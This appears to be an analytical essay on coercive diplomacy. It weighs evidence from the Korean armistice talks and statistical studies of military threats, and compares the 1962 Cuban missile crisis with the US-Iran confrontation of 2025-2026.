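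The two sides settled almost everything else that spring. From then on, the main obstacle to an armistice was a demand that Washington had added after the talks began. Truman had good moral reasons for the demand, but it held up the agreement, so a lack of military pressure can't be the whole explanation for the delay. Washington could have shortened the war by asking for less, as Ridgway had recommended.

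According to Boose, renewed military pressure in 1952 had no discernible effect on the negotiations. This counts against a reply that a defender of Kissinger could make, that China would have given way on prisoners too if it had still been losing men and ground. That year the UN Command carried out the heaviest air raids of the war on Pyongyang and attacked hydroelectric dams along the Yalu River, the border with China. In October it suspended the talks and resumed limited ground attacks. The ground attacks did not hurt the Chinese enough, and the bombing fell mainly on North Korean civilians. China built up its army in Korea to more than 1.5 million men.

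These attacks failed against an enemy that had spent months digging in, helped in part by the thirty-day offer. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence of what continued attacks might have achieved in the summer of 1951, when the Chinese army was exhausted and its defences were thin.

Much of the military pressure fell on China rather than the Soviet Union, which also weakens the charge that easing it prolonged the talks. By November 1951 the war was taking almost a third of China's budget. But Stalin had the final say over strategy, and he had little to lose from UN attacks on Chinese soldiers. He urged the Chinese and North Koreans to bargain hard because a longer war would drain American resolve and strain relations between the United States and its allies.

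### How the deadlock ended

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and his successors wanted to end the war. On 28 March the Communist side accepted an exchange of sick and wounded prisoners, which the UN Command had proposed before Stalin's death. Two days later Zhou suggested handing any prisoners who refused to go home to a neutral country. This conceded that prisoners could refuse repatriation, the principle that had blocked the talks for more than a year, and it followed an Indian plan that the UN General Assembly had endorsed in December.

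The main concession came in Zhou's speech, seven weeks before Eisenhower and his advisers decided on 20 May to widen the war, possibly with nuclear weapons, if the talks failed. That decision therefore can't explain the concession, even though Eisenhower later attributed the armistice to a nuclear warning. Eisenhower had mentioned nuclear weapons during his election campaign, however, and the Chinese may already have been worried about them.

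The warning was vague. According to a government memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles reported telling Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru in late May that if the talks collapsed, the United States would probably make a "stronger, rather than lesser, military exertion", and the war might spread. Dulles assumed Nehru would pass this on to Beijing. When Nehru brought it up again the next day, Dulles let the subject drop. Historians still disagree about such hints. Roger Dingman sees them as closer to requests for cooperation than to threats, while Rosemary Foot thinks they probably had some influence but did not decide the outcome.

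The UN Command presented its final terms on 25 May, and the Communist side accepted them on 4 June. In those weeks American aircraft were bombing irrigation dams near Pyongyang, and General Mark Clark, who had replaced Ridgway, warned publicly of a wider war. The UN Command also dropped two demands it had introduced that spring, both of which went against the Indian plan. Boose concludes that the combination of pressure and concessions worked, but that nobody can tell which parts mattered most.

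China also used force in the last weeks of the talks, against South Korea, an ally of the government it was negotiating with. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, opposed any armistice that left Korea divided, and in June he released about 25,000 prisoners to wreck the deal. The Chinese responded with heavy attacks on South Korean units and nearly destroyed two divisions. Rhee then promised to abide by the armistice, but he had also obtained a security treaty and a large aid package from Washington. Like Thieu twenty years later, he had come under military and financial pressure at the same time. The Chinese attacks also complicate Min's results, because China made them partly to gain ground before the armistice fixed the line, so progress in the talks helped cause the fighting.

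### What a larger offensive might have cost

Kissinger and Joy's charge depends on what would have happened if the UN Command had kept advancing in June 1951. Cohen and Hunter call this conjecture and give several reasons for doubt. The UN Command had 17 divisions facing 62 Chinese and North Korean ones, and would have needed at least three more to consider another large advance. Its supply lines would have grown longer as the enemy's grew shorter, and most of its member countries did not want to approach the Chinese border again. Van Fleet himself wrote that month that pursuing the enemy was "neither practical nor expedient".

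A successful advance towards the Chinese border might have improved the UN Command's odds of winning, but it might also have made China less willing to settle. The Chinese could accept a return to something like the pre-war border between North and South Korea. Boose suggests that if they had faced the loss of much of North Korea, they might have sent more men instead of negotiating.

Kissinger could have defended a more modest alternative to marching to the border, which was to continue limited attacks like those of September and October 1951 until both sides had signed. The UN Command suffered significant casualties in those attacks, and they offered no assurance of a quick end to the war. But by Boose's figures, the UN Command had more than 125,000 casualties and the other side about 250,000 in the fifteen months of fighting after the talks deadlocked over prisoners. Further limited attacks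 in the winter of 1951 could have been worthwhile even with a fairly small chance of preventing that later fighting, provided that China had been willing to give way on the prisoners as well as on the demarcation line.

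## How often do threats backed by force succeed?

The Korean talks are one case, and if Gartzke is right that chance helps decide crises, we need many cases to learn how often threats work. In *Force without War* (1978), Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan listed 215 occasions between 1946 and 1975 when the United States used its armed forces for political ends without going to war. In a smaller sample, they judged that events had usually gone the way Washington wanted after six months, but much less often after three years. American forces took part in every incident, however, so the list can't show how similar crises would have gone without them.

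### A count of 210 demands

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened force if it refused. A threat counts as successful if the target complied with the main substance of the demand before being forced to. Of the 210 threats, 87 (41%) succeeded.

Under this strict test, a threat succeeds only if the target complies fully without a war. Stalin's demands on Finland in 1939 count as a failure because the Finns refused and the Soviet army had to fight for the land. The Soviet Union ended up with more territory than Stalin had asked for, but lost perhaps 127,000 lives. Partial compliance doesn't count as success either. In January 2025 Donald Trump said that the United States needed to own Greenland and could use military force or economic coercion to get it. In September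 2026 Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that lets the United States expand its military presence there (Deni 2026, *Does Coercion Work as a Tool of Statecraft?*). The United States got much less than it had demanded, but probably more than it would have got without a threat.

Sechser compared the success rates of different kinds of threat:

| Threats made | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
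| With a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Without one | 48 | 12.5% |
| By the side with the larger military budget | 163 | 36% |
| By the side with the smaller budget | 47 | 60% |
| By a nuclear-armed state against a non-nuclear one | 33 | 18% |
| Without that nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| By democracies | 65 | 40% |
| By other governments | 145 | 42% |

The gap between threats with and without a show of force is the largest in the table, but these are raw comparisons. A government that cares a lot about a dispute is more likely both to mobilise and to press on until it gets its way, so some of the gap may reflect how much governments cared.

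Missing cases may also exaggerate the gap in success rates between threats made with and without a show of force. If a target gives in at once, the challenger has no reason to move troops, so these early successes ought to raise the success rate without a show of force. But such threats might stay private, and newspapers of the time reported more than 90% of the cases Sechser found, so the data may leave them out. The true success rate without a show of force is probably higher than 12.5%.

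Sechser's data have two larger gaps for a government deciding what to do with its forces during talks. He recorded whether the challenger mobilised or held conspicuous manoeuvres, but not whether it then kept those forces at the same level, added to them or sent them home. He also left out threats between states already at war, reasoning that they probably work differently. That would exclude the threats exchanged during the Korean armistice talks and Kissinger's negotiations with Hanoi.

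### Negotiations in 92 wars

Min's data cover the wars that Sechser left out. *Quantifying Two Centuries of War*, a chapter of *Words of War*, describes a day-by-day record of 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Min counts a day as negotiation if official representatives were exchanging or weighing offers to end the fighting, directly or through a mediator. The 189 periods of negotiation covered 17% of all war days, and 49 of them (26%) ended a war.

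"Success" here means only that the fighting stopped, regardless of who got the better terms. It is also a crude measure of progress, because two of the Korean War's three periods of talks count as failures, including the one that settled nearly every issue except the prisoners.

Talks that the warring states sought themselves ended the war 34% of the time, compared with 14.5% for talks that resulted mainly from outside pressure. Min may be right that outside pressure makes it easier to talk without meaning to settle, but outsiders also tend to step in when the two sides don't want to talk, and those wars would be hard to settle anyway. In an earlier article, *Talking While Fighting*, Min found that negotiations have been more frequent in wars since 1945 but are a much poorer sign that the war is about to end.

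Min measured the fighting by scoring 1,708 battles as wins for one side or the other and adding up the results of the previous sixty days. Every battle has the same weight, and almost half of them come from the two world wars. An army that doesn't fight adds nothing to the score, whatever its size. The data can therefore help show whether winning battles leads the other side to negotiate, but not what a large force achieves without fighting.

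### Political costs or military advantage?

Post and Sechser's *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* (2024) uses new data on coercive threats in crises to compare two explanations for why shows of force seem to work. The political explanation is that a government would lose face if it backed down after a public mobilisation. The military explanation, which follows Slantchev, is that the troops improve the government's chance of winning.

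They find that mobilising during a crisis makes compellent threats more effective, probably because it shifts the local balance of power rather than because of its political effects. Sechser's earlier figures for democracies weakly support this. If threats worked mainly because leaders feared losing face, we would expect threats from governments that answer to voters to succeed more often, and they don't.

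The two explanations have different consequences for posture. If shows of force worked politically, almost any conspicuous move might do, even one of little use in a war. If they work by shifting the local balance, the forces must be able to affect the particular fight, and the leverage disappears when they leave. *Strength in Signals*, Post's thesis that preceded this article, had already separated land, naval and air signals to see whether some demonstrate resolve better than others. The 2024 result also fits the argument of *The Truth About Tripwires* that small forces rarely deter.

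This is the best direct evidence on the question, but it concerns forces that moved during a crisis. It does not show that keeping them in place for another year would win anything more. Governments also choose when to mobilise, and may do so mostly when they expect the other side to give way.

### Why stronger states succeed less often

A local military advantage helps a threat succeed but a general one doesn't, which seems odd. In Sechser's data, the side that spent less on its military got its way 60% of the time, compared with 36% for the side that spent more. The American record is particularly poor. Cebul notes that a 2003 study by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin of fifteen prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy found no complete successes, and more failures than qualified successes.

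Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, argues that stronger states fail more often because they ask for more. The model works like the example in which A chose between demanding 0.7 and 0.9 of a prize. Here a target is either tough, meaning that it minds the costs of war less, or weak, and only a weak one would accept the risky demand. The coercer does better with the risky demand when

chance that the target is tough < (weak target's cost of war − tough target's cost) / (weak target's cost + coercer's cost)

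Suppose there is a 40% chance that the target is tough. Greater military strength improves the coercer's odds of winning, lowers its own costs and raises its target's:

| | Weaker coercer | Stronger coercer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Coercer's cost of war | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Target's cost if weak | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Target's cost if tough | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Safe demand | 0.60 | 0.75 |
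| Risky demand | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Average result of the risky demand | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Better choice | Safe | Risky |
| Chance that the target accepts | 100% | 60% |

The weaker coercer always gets what it asks for, which is 0.60. The stronger one has to fight four times in ten but gets 0.76 on average. In a dataset that records only success or failure, the weaker state would look much better at coercion.

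By the same reasoning, threats should work more often against targets with a reputation for toughness, because coercers demand less of them. Giving in to a modest demand therefore does not necessarily show that a government is weak.

The model also suggests why troops that arrive during a crisis could help when a large military budget doesn't. A state knows its budget when it decides what to demand, so a bigger budget leads to a bigger demand. Troops that arrive afterwards improve the state's odds of winning while the demand stays the same. For example, a tough target would refuse a demand of 0.70 from the weaker coercer in the table. If the coercer then mobilised and raised its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, a tough target with the same costs would accept.

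A force that has been in place for a year is more like the military budget, because both sides knew about it before the latest demands. Any leverage it provides may lead to better terms rather than a higher success rate. That effect could easily be absent from Sechser's dataset, which records the type of demand, such as territory or a change of policy, but has no common scale for its size.

Real coercers can haggle, which Sechser's model rules out. In 1939 Stalin moderated his demands on Finland at several points, and his negotiators pointed at islands on a map and asked the Finns whether they would perhaps give up this one. The Finns recognized that the question was meant to test their resolve and refused to cooperate. Haggling can therefore help a coercer learn how tough its target is, but only if the target's response reveals something.

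### The fear of the next demand

Another explanation is that conceding to a strong state encourages it to make further demands. In the table, a weak target would give the stronger coercer up to 0.90 if this were their only dispute. Suppose there is a 50% chance of another dispute over something equally valuable. If the target concedes now, the coercer will know it is weak and demand 0.90 next time. If it refuses and fights, the coercer will think it is tough and demand only 0.75. Refusing therefore has a 50% chance of saving the target 0.15 later, an expected saving of 0.075, so the most it will concede now falls from 0.90 to 0.825.

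A coercer that understood this could lower its demand to 0.825, and the threat would work as often as before. It could also offer the target something in return. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that strong states often fail to do either, because their strength contributes to information problems that make this damage to reputation hard for them to judge. On this account a refusal results from a mistake, whereas in the demand model it results from a risk that was sensible to take. Success rates alone don't show which is more common.

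The coercer could also solve the problem by convincingly promising not to make further demands, but its strength makes that harder too. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so, and finds support for this in a survey of Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China. Pauly calls this the "assurance dilemma" in *The Art of Coercion*.

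### Were American threats once more convincing?

Chamberlain argues in *Cheap Threats* that American threats have become less convincing because war places a smaller burden on Americans than it did during the Cold War. Chamberlain finds that 55% of American threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25% afterwards, which is consistent with this argument.

Those percentages come from only nineteen cases, eleven from the Cold War and eight from later. Sechser disputes three of the Cold War successes:

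- **China, 1953.** There is no evidence that Dulles's nuclear hint ever reached Beijing, and China conceded nothing new afterwards.
- **Syria, 1970.** The United States sent ships to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. Washington wanted to keep the Soviet Union out, and what stopped the tanks was breakdowns and the Jordanian army.
- **North Vietnam, 1972.** The December bombing barely changed the terms. The United States also had to carry out its threat, which is hard to call a successful threat.

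Without these three, the Cold War rate drops to 27%, and the difference nearly disappears. Sechser says the three cases are too ambiguous to support the idea of a golden age of American threats, not that they are clear failures. This seems right, and the same problem affects every success rate based on a small number of crises, since a historian's judgement about three of them can halve the rate.

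### The disputes that never reach the data

A deeper problem with all of these figures is that governments don't make threats at random. They usually threaten openly only after quieter pressure has failed. If a state is strong enough, many opponents will give way before it threatens them, and those successes don't appear in lists of threats.

Suppose a stronger and a weaker state each have 100 disputes, and each makes an open threat whenever its opponent doesn't give way quietly:

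| | Stronger state | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent gives way quietly | 60 | 10 |
| Open threats | 40 | 90 |
| Open threats that succeed | 12 | 36 |
| Success rate of open threats | 30% | 40% |
| Disputes won without a war | 72 | 46 |

The stronger state gets its way far more often than the weaker one, but its open threats fail more often because the opponents who would have been easy to frighten have already given in. Counting only open threats would therefore make the weaker state look better at coercion.

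If the stronger state then withdrew the forces behind its quiet successes, it might end up in the weaker state's position. Its open threats would succeed 40% of the time instead of 30%, but it would lose 26 disputes that it used to win. This matters for posture because quiet concessions are the expected effect of keeping a steady force in the background.

People can use this argument to explain away almost any record of failure. Nobody has a list of the quiet concessions, so anyone can claim there were many. The argument is more convincing when it yields a testable prediction.

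*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) found support for such predictions in data that Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected on deterrence. In each of 58 crises since 1885, one state threatened another, and a third state, the defender, warned the first not to attack. The warning worked in 34 of them.

Strong defenders usually succeeded. Major powers that warned off minor ones succeeded in 18 of 20 cases, compared with 16 of the other 38. After 1945, nuclear-armed defenders succeeded in 12 of 15 cases and other defenders in 2 of 9. Challengers knew about the defenders' strength before they were warned, so fear of that strength probably doesn't explain why the warnings worked.

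Fearon thinks these challengers had picked issues over which they doubted the major power would bother to fight. Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1961, shortly after Kuwait had negotiated its independence from Britain. Libya threatened to intervene in Chad in 1983, after France had withdrawn its troops and had not opposed an earlier Libyan advance. Iraq and Libya learned from the warnings that Britain and France still cared. The defender bordered the state it was protecting in only one of the fifteen nuclear cases, compared with five of the nine others, which suggests that challengers mostly avoided threatening nuclear powers' closest interests.

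The choice of issue also helps explain why strong defenders do well in Fearon's data while strong challengers do badly in Sechser's. A weak state that challenges a strong one will look for an issue the strong one might concede, while a strong state can demand something its target badly wants to keep.

Fearon's less obvious prediction concerns alliances. A would-be challenger can infer from an alliance that the defender will probably fight, so only the most determined challengers should start a crisis. Because the crises that still happen should be the hard ones, warnings on behalf of allies should fail more often than other warnings. The data are consistent with this. Where deterrence failed, defenders were somewhat more likely to fight for an ally than for another state, yet their warnings on behalf of allies were less likely to succeed. The pattern for geographical closeness was the same,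 but less reliable. Defenders were also more likely to fight for an important trading partner, but their warnings on its behalf were no less successful, which doesn't fit the pattern. These findings are tentative because they rest on only 58 crises, 24 of them failures, but the result for alliances is hard to explain without something like Fearon's argument.

In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) apply the same reasoning to nuclear threats meant to compel, which appear very ineffective in Sechser's table. A target that starts or continues a dispute with a nuclear power has usually already taken that power's weapons into account. They conclude that a nuclear threat can still work if it reveals that the coercer has far more at stake than the target thought, or if the target did not know about the arsenal or did not expect the threat. They add that these circumstances are uncommon.

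## Why did threats and offers settle the Cuban crisis of 1962 but not the dispute with Iran in 2025 and 2026?

Two American attempts at coercive diplomacy show how a government put its threat together and what it offered alongside it, which a success rate doesn't. In 1962 the United States got the Soviet Union to take its nuclear missiles out of Cuba within weeks and without a war. In 2025 and 2026 it tried to get Iran to stop enriching uranium, which makes reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for bombs. Both times the Americans gathered a large force, set deadlines, sent the navy to stop ships and kept talking. The attempt with Iran led to two wars, and there was still no settlement in early December 2026.

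### George's four choices

The political scientist Alexander George studied such attempts for more than twenty years. In his chapters of George and Simons' *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, he argues that a government designing a threat has to make four choices:

- what to demand
- whether to create a sense of urgency, and how
- what punishment to threaten, and how to make it believable and painful enough
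- whether to add an offer, which can be anything from a face-saving gesture to a large concession

A bigger demand gives the opponent more reason to resist. If it also exceeds what the coercing state needs, that state will be less willing to make sacrifices for it. George distinguished three levels of ambition: getting an opponent to stop short of its goal, to undo what it has done, or to change its government.

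Urgency can come from a stated deadline or from military alerts. An ultimatum combines a demand, a time limit and a threat. George also described two weaker approaches. In "try-and-see", a government takes one step and waits for the effect. In the "gradual turning of the screw", it announces that pressure will keep rising but sets no deadline. Any force used should be just enough to show that more could follow.

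George warned that coercive diplomacy tempts leaders of powerful states, who may think they can frighten a weaker opponent at little risk even when that opponent cares far more about the outcome.

Schelling's point about assurances can be added to this with some simple arithmetic. Suppose punishment would cost the target *H*. The target thinks it will suffer this with probability *r* if it refuses the demand, and with probability *a* even if it complies. It should comply only if the demand costs it less than

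(*r* − *a*) × *H*

If *H* is 100, *r* is 90% and *a* is 10%, the target will give up at most 80. If it comes to see a 60% chance of attack even after it complies, it will give up at most 30. Making an attack certain if it refuses would raise that only to 40. A build-up that makes an attack look ten points more likely whether or not the target complies gains nothing. An offer adds its value multiplied by the target's estimate of the chance of receiving it, so an offer worth 20 with an estimated chance of 50% adds 10.

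### Cuba, October and November 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy publicly demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles and announced a naval "quarantine", a blockade limited to offensive weapons. The quarantine began on 24 October.

Kennedy publicly demanded only that the Soviet Union remove the missiles it had placed in Cuba that year. He could have demanded much more. His administration had been trying covertly to overthrow Fidel Castro's government, and an invasion would have removed both Castro and the missiles.

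Schelling observed that the quarantine had some of the quality of deterrence, because it left the Soviet government about 48 hours to decide whether its ships should seek a collision. Ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. But the quarantine could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, where crews were still working. American bombers and an invasion force that grew to about 100,000 soldiers and 40,000 marines threatened those missiles.

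On 26 October Khrushchev suggested privately that he could withdraw the weapons if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy accepted the first proposal in writing. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove the Jupiters within four or five months, provided Moscow kept this secret. Robert Kennedy wanted an answer the next day. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

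Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba was both an offer and an assurance. Khrushchev said he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba, and he had to worry that the Americans would invade once the missiles were gone. The pledge reduced that fear, the *a* in the arithmetic above, and Kennedy gave up only an invasion he was already reluctant to launch.

Kennedy's private promise to remove the missiles from Turkey may have mattered less than people assumed when it became public. Soviet records suggest that Khrushchev had already decided to accept Kennedy's public terms when the Soviet ambassador's report of the promise reached the leadership. Kennedy may also have been ready to concede more. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose an open trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, in case the private offer failed.

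### The force Kennedy held steady

The two sides still had to settle the details, and the hardest was whether the Soviet Il-28 bombers in Cuba had to leave. Kennedy said they did because they were offensive weapons, while Khrushchev said they were obsolete and had not been part of the bargain.

Kennedy kept the quarantine in place during this argument, apart from a two-day pause while the UN secretary-general visited Havana. The invasion force stayed ready, and in mid-November marines rehearsed a landing in North Carolina. The missiles had left by then, but Robert Kennedy told a Soviet contact that he needed an answer on the bombers before the president's press conference on 20 November. Khrushchev agreed that day to remove them within thirty days, and the president lifted the quarantine.

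The quarantine of Cuba is a good example of a steady military posture helping to finish a negotiation, but it had advantages that other cases lacked. It lasted only 27 days, so it put little strain on the Americans. Khrushchev had already agreed to remove the missiles, and the bombers mattered much less to him. American aircraft could photograph the weapons leaving on the decks of ships. Moscow also knew what would end the quarantine and gained nothing by waiting, whereas the Chinese in Korea could use each quiet week to dig in.

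Schelling argued that a demand has to fit the timetable of the threat behind it. A threat to bomb Cuba on Thursday, for example, would be useless if the Russians had until the following month to leave, because the bombs would fall before the deadline. If compliance takes years, the coercing state needs a pledge, a hostage or some way to renew the pressure later. The Soviet Union could ship its missiles home in two weeks, so the settlement required very little trust.

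Kennedy never gave Khrushchev the unconditional pledge not to invade Cuba that he wanted, because Castro refused to allow inspections on the island. The settlement also depended partly on luck, so this one success doesn't prove that combining threats with offers is reliable. The crisis could easily have ended in war. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, apparently without Moscow's approval.

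### Iran: the talks and strikes of 2025

In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although Iran was complying with it. In early March 2025 he reportedly wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, giving him sixty days to reach a new agreement or face military strikes.

Khamenei at first refused to negotiate. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The United States and Iran Must Overcome Four Challenges* (2025), he changed his mind by the end of March 2025, after his advisers warned that more sanctions and military strikes could bring down the regime. The United States and Iran held five rounds of talks in April and May.

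The American offers during those weeks were hard to rely on. Washington had promised to pause new sanctions while the talks went on, but imposed more after the 11 May round. It paused them in early June to encourage Iran to accept a proposal, then sanctioned several dozen Iranian people and companies a few days later. Iran rejected the proposal.

The sixth round of talks was due on 15 June. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran with American help, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. The Carnegie Endowment puts the dead at 1,190 in Iran and at least 28 in Israel. Trump said the sixty days had run out, but many Iranians concluded that the talks had been cover for the attack.

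### The build-up of early 2026

By February 2026 the United States had gathered its largest force in the Middle East since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Arc Digital's *Trump, Iran, and the Limits of Bullying*. On 19 February Trump gave Iran 10 to 15 days to make a deal.

In an interview recorded that same day, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said the president was "curious" why Iran had not "capitulated". *Iran* (Oelofse and Ford, 2026) quotes him asking why, with so much American sea power nearby, the Iranians had not come forward and said what they were prepared to do. George's warning about powerful states fits this remark closely, because Witkoff was treating the size of the fleet as a reason to concede without asking what Iran would lose by conceding.

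The two governments publicly disagreed about what Washington was demanding. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the talks were about making sure that its nuclear programme, "including enrichment", stayed peaceful. A White House official replied that Iran could not enrich uranium at all, Fortune (2026) reported.

The last round of talks before the war was in Geneva on 26 February. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) describes Iran's proposal, based on accounts from officials who knew its contents. Iran would stop enriching for several years, then resume on a scale meant to fuel research reactors. It would not stockpile enriched gas and would accept broad international inspection. It also offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. Iran had held about 441 kilograms of this material in June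 2025.

The White House wanted no enrichment, the dismantling of Iran's nuclear facilities and the removal of its enriched uranium. Iran's offer would have allowed enrichment up to 20% with advanced centrifuges. Davenport, an arms control specialist critical of the war, accepts that these terms were too loose to be a good barrier to a bomb. But this was an opening offer, the Omani mediator reported substantial progress, and the two sides agreed to hold technical talks on 2 March.

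The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, nine days after Trump set a deadline of 10 to 15 days and two days before the next meeting.

### From the blockade to the memorandum and back

Pakistan helped to arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. Three days later Vice President JD Vance talked with Iranian negotiators in Islamabad for 21 hours. *US eyes potential second round of in-person talks with Iran* (Liptak, Treene and Cancryn, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a 20-year pause in enrichment and the Iranians offered five years. On 13 April the US Navy began stopping ships bound to and from Iranian ports. Iran had already closed the Strait of Hormuz to most traffic.

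Late that month Iran offered to reopen the strait if the United States lifted the blockade and ended the war, leaving the nuclear programme for later. Secretary of State Marco Rubio ruled out any deal that did not cover the programme. AP's *Despite a new proposal from Iran, ceasefire negotiations with US* reported that the navy had three carrier groups in the region by then.

The memorandum that Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June came closer to Iran's sequence than to Rubio's. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, sets out its main terms:

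- Both sides would end military operations and refrain from threatening or using force against each other.
- Iran would reopen the strait at once and would never acquire nuclear weapons.
- It would at least dilute its enriched uranium, under international supervision.
- The United States would allow Iranian oil sales immediately and end all sanctions as part of the process.
- The two sides would negotiate enrichment and the other nuclear questions within 60 days, or longer if both agreed.

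Negotiators met at the Bürgenstock resort in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June. They set up a committee and working groups, but an Iranian spokesman said there was "no discussion of details" on the nuclear issue.

Later that month the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back. The teams still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. According to the Russian magazine Expert, the United States suspended the blockade on 18 June and resumed it on 13 July. In August Trump told his envoys to stop negotiating and kept the blockade, hoping to force Iran back to talks, according to Ynet's *Trump halts Iran talks, shifts to long-term strategy to 'strangle' Tehran* (2026).

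Kennedy kept his blockade of Cuba until the Soviet Union had agreed to his last demand, but Trump lifted his blockade of Iran before the nuclear negotiations had properly begun. He kept American troops around Iran during the June talks, though the memorandum had just ruled out using them. He had a good reason to lift the blockade, since Iran would probably not have reopened the strait otherwise. Khrushchev had no comparable hold on the American economy in 1962. The June exchange therefore removed the most immediate pressure on both sides and left little except the threat of another war to push them to settle the nuclear question, which was the hardest one.

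By autumn the deadlines had become very loose. On 19 November Trump said he was in no hurry to decide about further fighting before January. Three days later he said he was inclined to resume major operations after the start of 2027 if there was no deal, according to Israel National News' *Trump considers resuming major military strikes on Iran in 2027*. On 4 December Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions. One of them, according to Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026), was that American forces leave the areas around Iran, so Iran was now demanding the withdrawal of the forces that were supposed to make it concede.

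On 6 December, Araghchi repeated the offer to reopen the strait. He said Washington would first have to rebuild trust and give up economic pressure and military coercion, according to the Iranian state television report *Araghchi* (Press TV, 2026).

### How the cases differ

| | Cuba, 1962 | Iran, February 2026 | Iran, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American demand | Remove missiles and bombers | No enrichment, no nuclear facilities, no enriched uranium | Verifiable nuclear commitments from the outset |
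| Time needed to comply | Weeks | Years | Years |
| Assurance | Pledge not to invade | Weak, after the strikes during the 2025 talks | Trump says new Israeli strikes would "make sense" |
| Offer | Jupiters leave Turkey | Includes free fuel for research reactors | Trump says he no longer wants an agreement |
| Deadline | An answer the next day | 10 to 15 days, with war after nine | None before January 2027 |

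Domestic politics also differed. Many senators wanted Kennedy to be tougher on Cuba, and Schelling thought their anger may have helped by showing Moscow that the president's patience had political limits. In 2026, American voters wanted less fighting. *Trump says no Iran deal* (Croucher, 2026) notes that Vance himself blamed the war for the Republican losses in November.

Kennedy could also hide his most embarrassing concession, but Washington published the June memorandum on the day Trump signed it, and members of both parties attacked it as a win for Iran. In Iran, hardliners had seen the speaker of parliament hurt politically by his link to the interim agreement. "Everyone is scared of being the softest hardliner," the former American diplomat Alan Eyre said in *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times.

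The two governments also faced different demands. Kennedy coerced the Soviet Union into withdrawing weapons from Cuba, which humiliated Khrushchev but did not leave his country open to attack. Iran's leaders had to consider giving up a programme that some of them saw as protection for the regime itself.

### Why did Iran refuse?

There are four common explanations for why threats and offers did not settle the dispute with Iran, and each corresponds to one part of Iran's calculation: the demand required Iran to give up too much, the assurance was worthless, Iran doubted the threat, or Iran thought it could bear the punishment.

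The United States wanted a permanent ban on enrichment, which Iran regards as a sovereign right. Araghchi reportedly called the offer of free fuel "an assault on our dignity". Yielding to a foreign threat could also have encouraged opponents at home, only weeks after security forces had killed large numbers of protesters. These reasons explain well why Iran would not accept a permanent ban. They explain less after the war began, because Washington reduced its demand to a 20-year suspension in April, and in June Trump suggested he would accept 15 years. Iran had offered five, so a compromise of about ten should have been within reach if duration had been the main obstacle. Fear for the regime doesn't always lead to defiance either, since it had also pushed Khamenei towards talks in March 2025.

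Twice in nine months, an attack on Iran came just before a scheduled meeting. An Iranian leader could reasonably doubt any assurance that another concession would prevent a third attack. Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* suggests that such doubts are common when the coercer is strong, but the two attacks gave Iran much more specific grounds for them.

Iran's behaviour since then fits this explanation. It asks for benefits that it can collect at once, such as the release of frozen money, and puts off nuclear concessions that would be hard to reverse. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, its conditions also include guarantees against further attacks. Iran's return to talks after both attacks is only weak evidence against this explanation, because attending a meeting commits a government to very little, whereas shipping out its uranium would deprive Iran of a major source of leverage.

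The United States also has reason to distrust Iran, which ran a secret weapons programme until 2003 and has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites since June 2025. If the United States lifts the blockade first, Iran may keep its uranium. Qatar's mediators proposed smaller steps so that neither side would have to trust the other for long, at least at the start. Under their two-day plan, the United States would lift the blockade and release some funds as Iran admitted inspectors, and the strait would reopen on the second day.

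Before the war, Iran had some reason to doubt the American threat. Arc Digital points out that in 2025 Trump had bombed the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, and then stopped without ending their attacks. Iranian leaders may have expected another short campaign that they could survive. After 28 February they could hardly doubt that the United States would bomb them, yet they still refused its terms in April. Doubt may therefore help explain the failure in Geneva, but it can explain the failure in Islamabad only if Iran doubted how long Americans would keep fighting.

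By November each government was acting as if it could wait longer than the other. Reuters reported that the Republican election losses had emboldened Tehran, which increased its demands and insisted that Washington move first. Trump meanwhile was relying on the blockade, which had turned back 163 ships by 4 December, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Oil prices were still more than 30% above their pre-war level. As in Rubinstein's model, the side that suffers less from delay should have the advantage, but each government seems to have thought it was that side.

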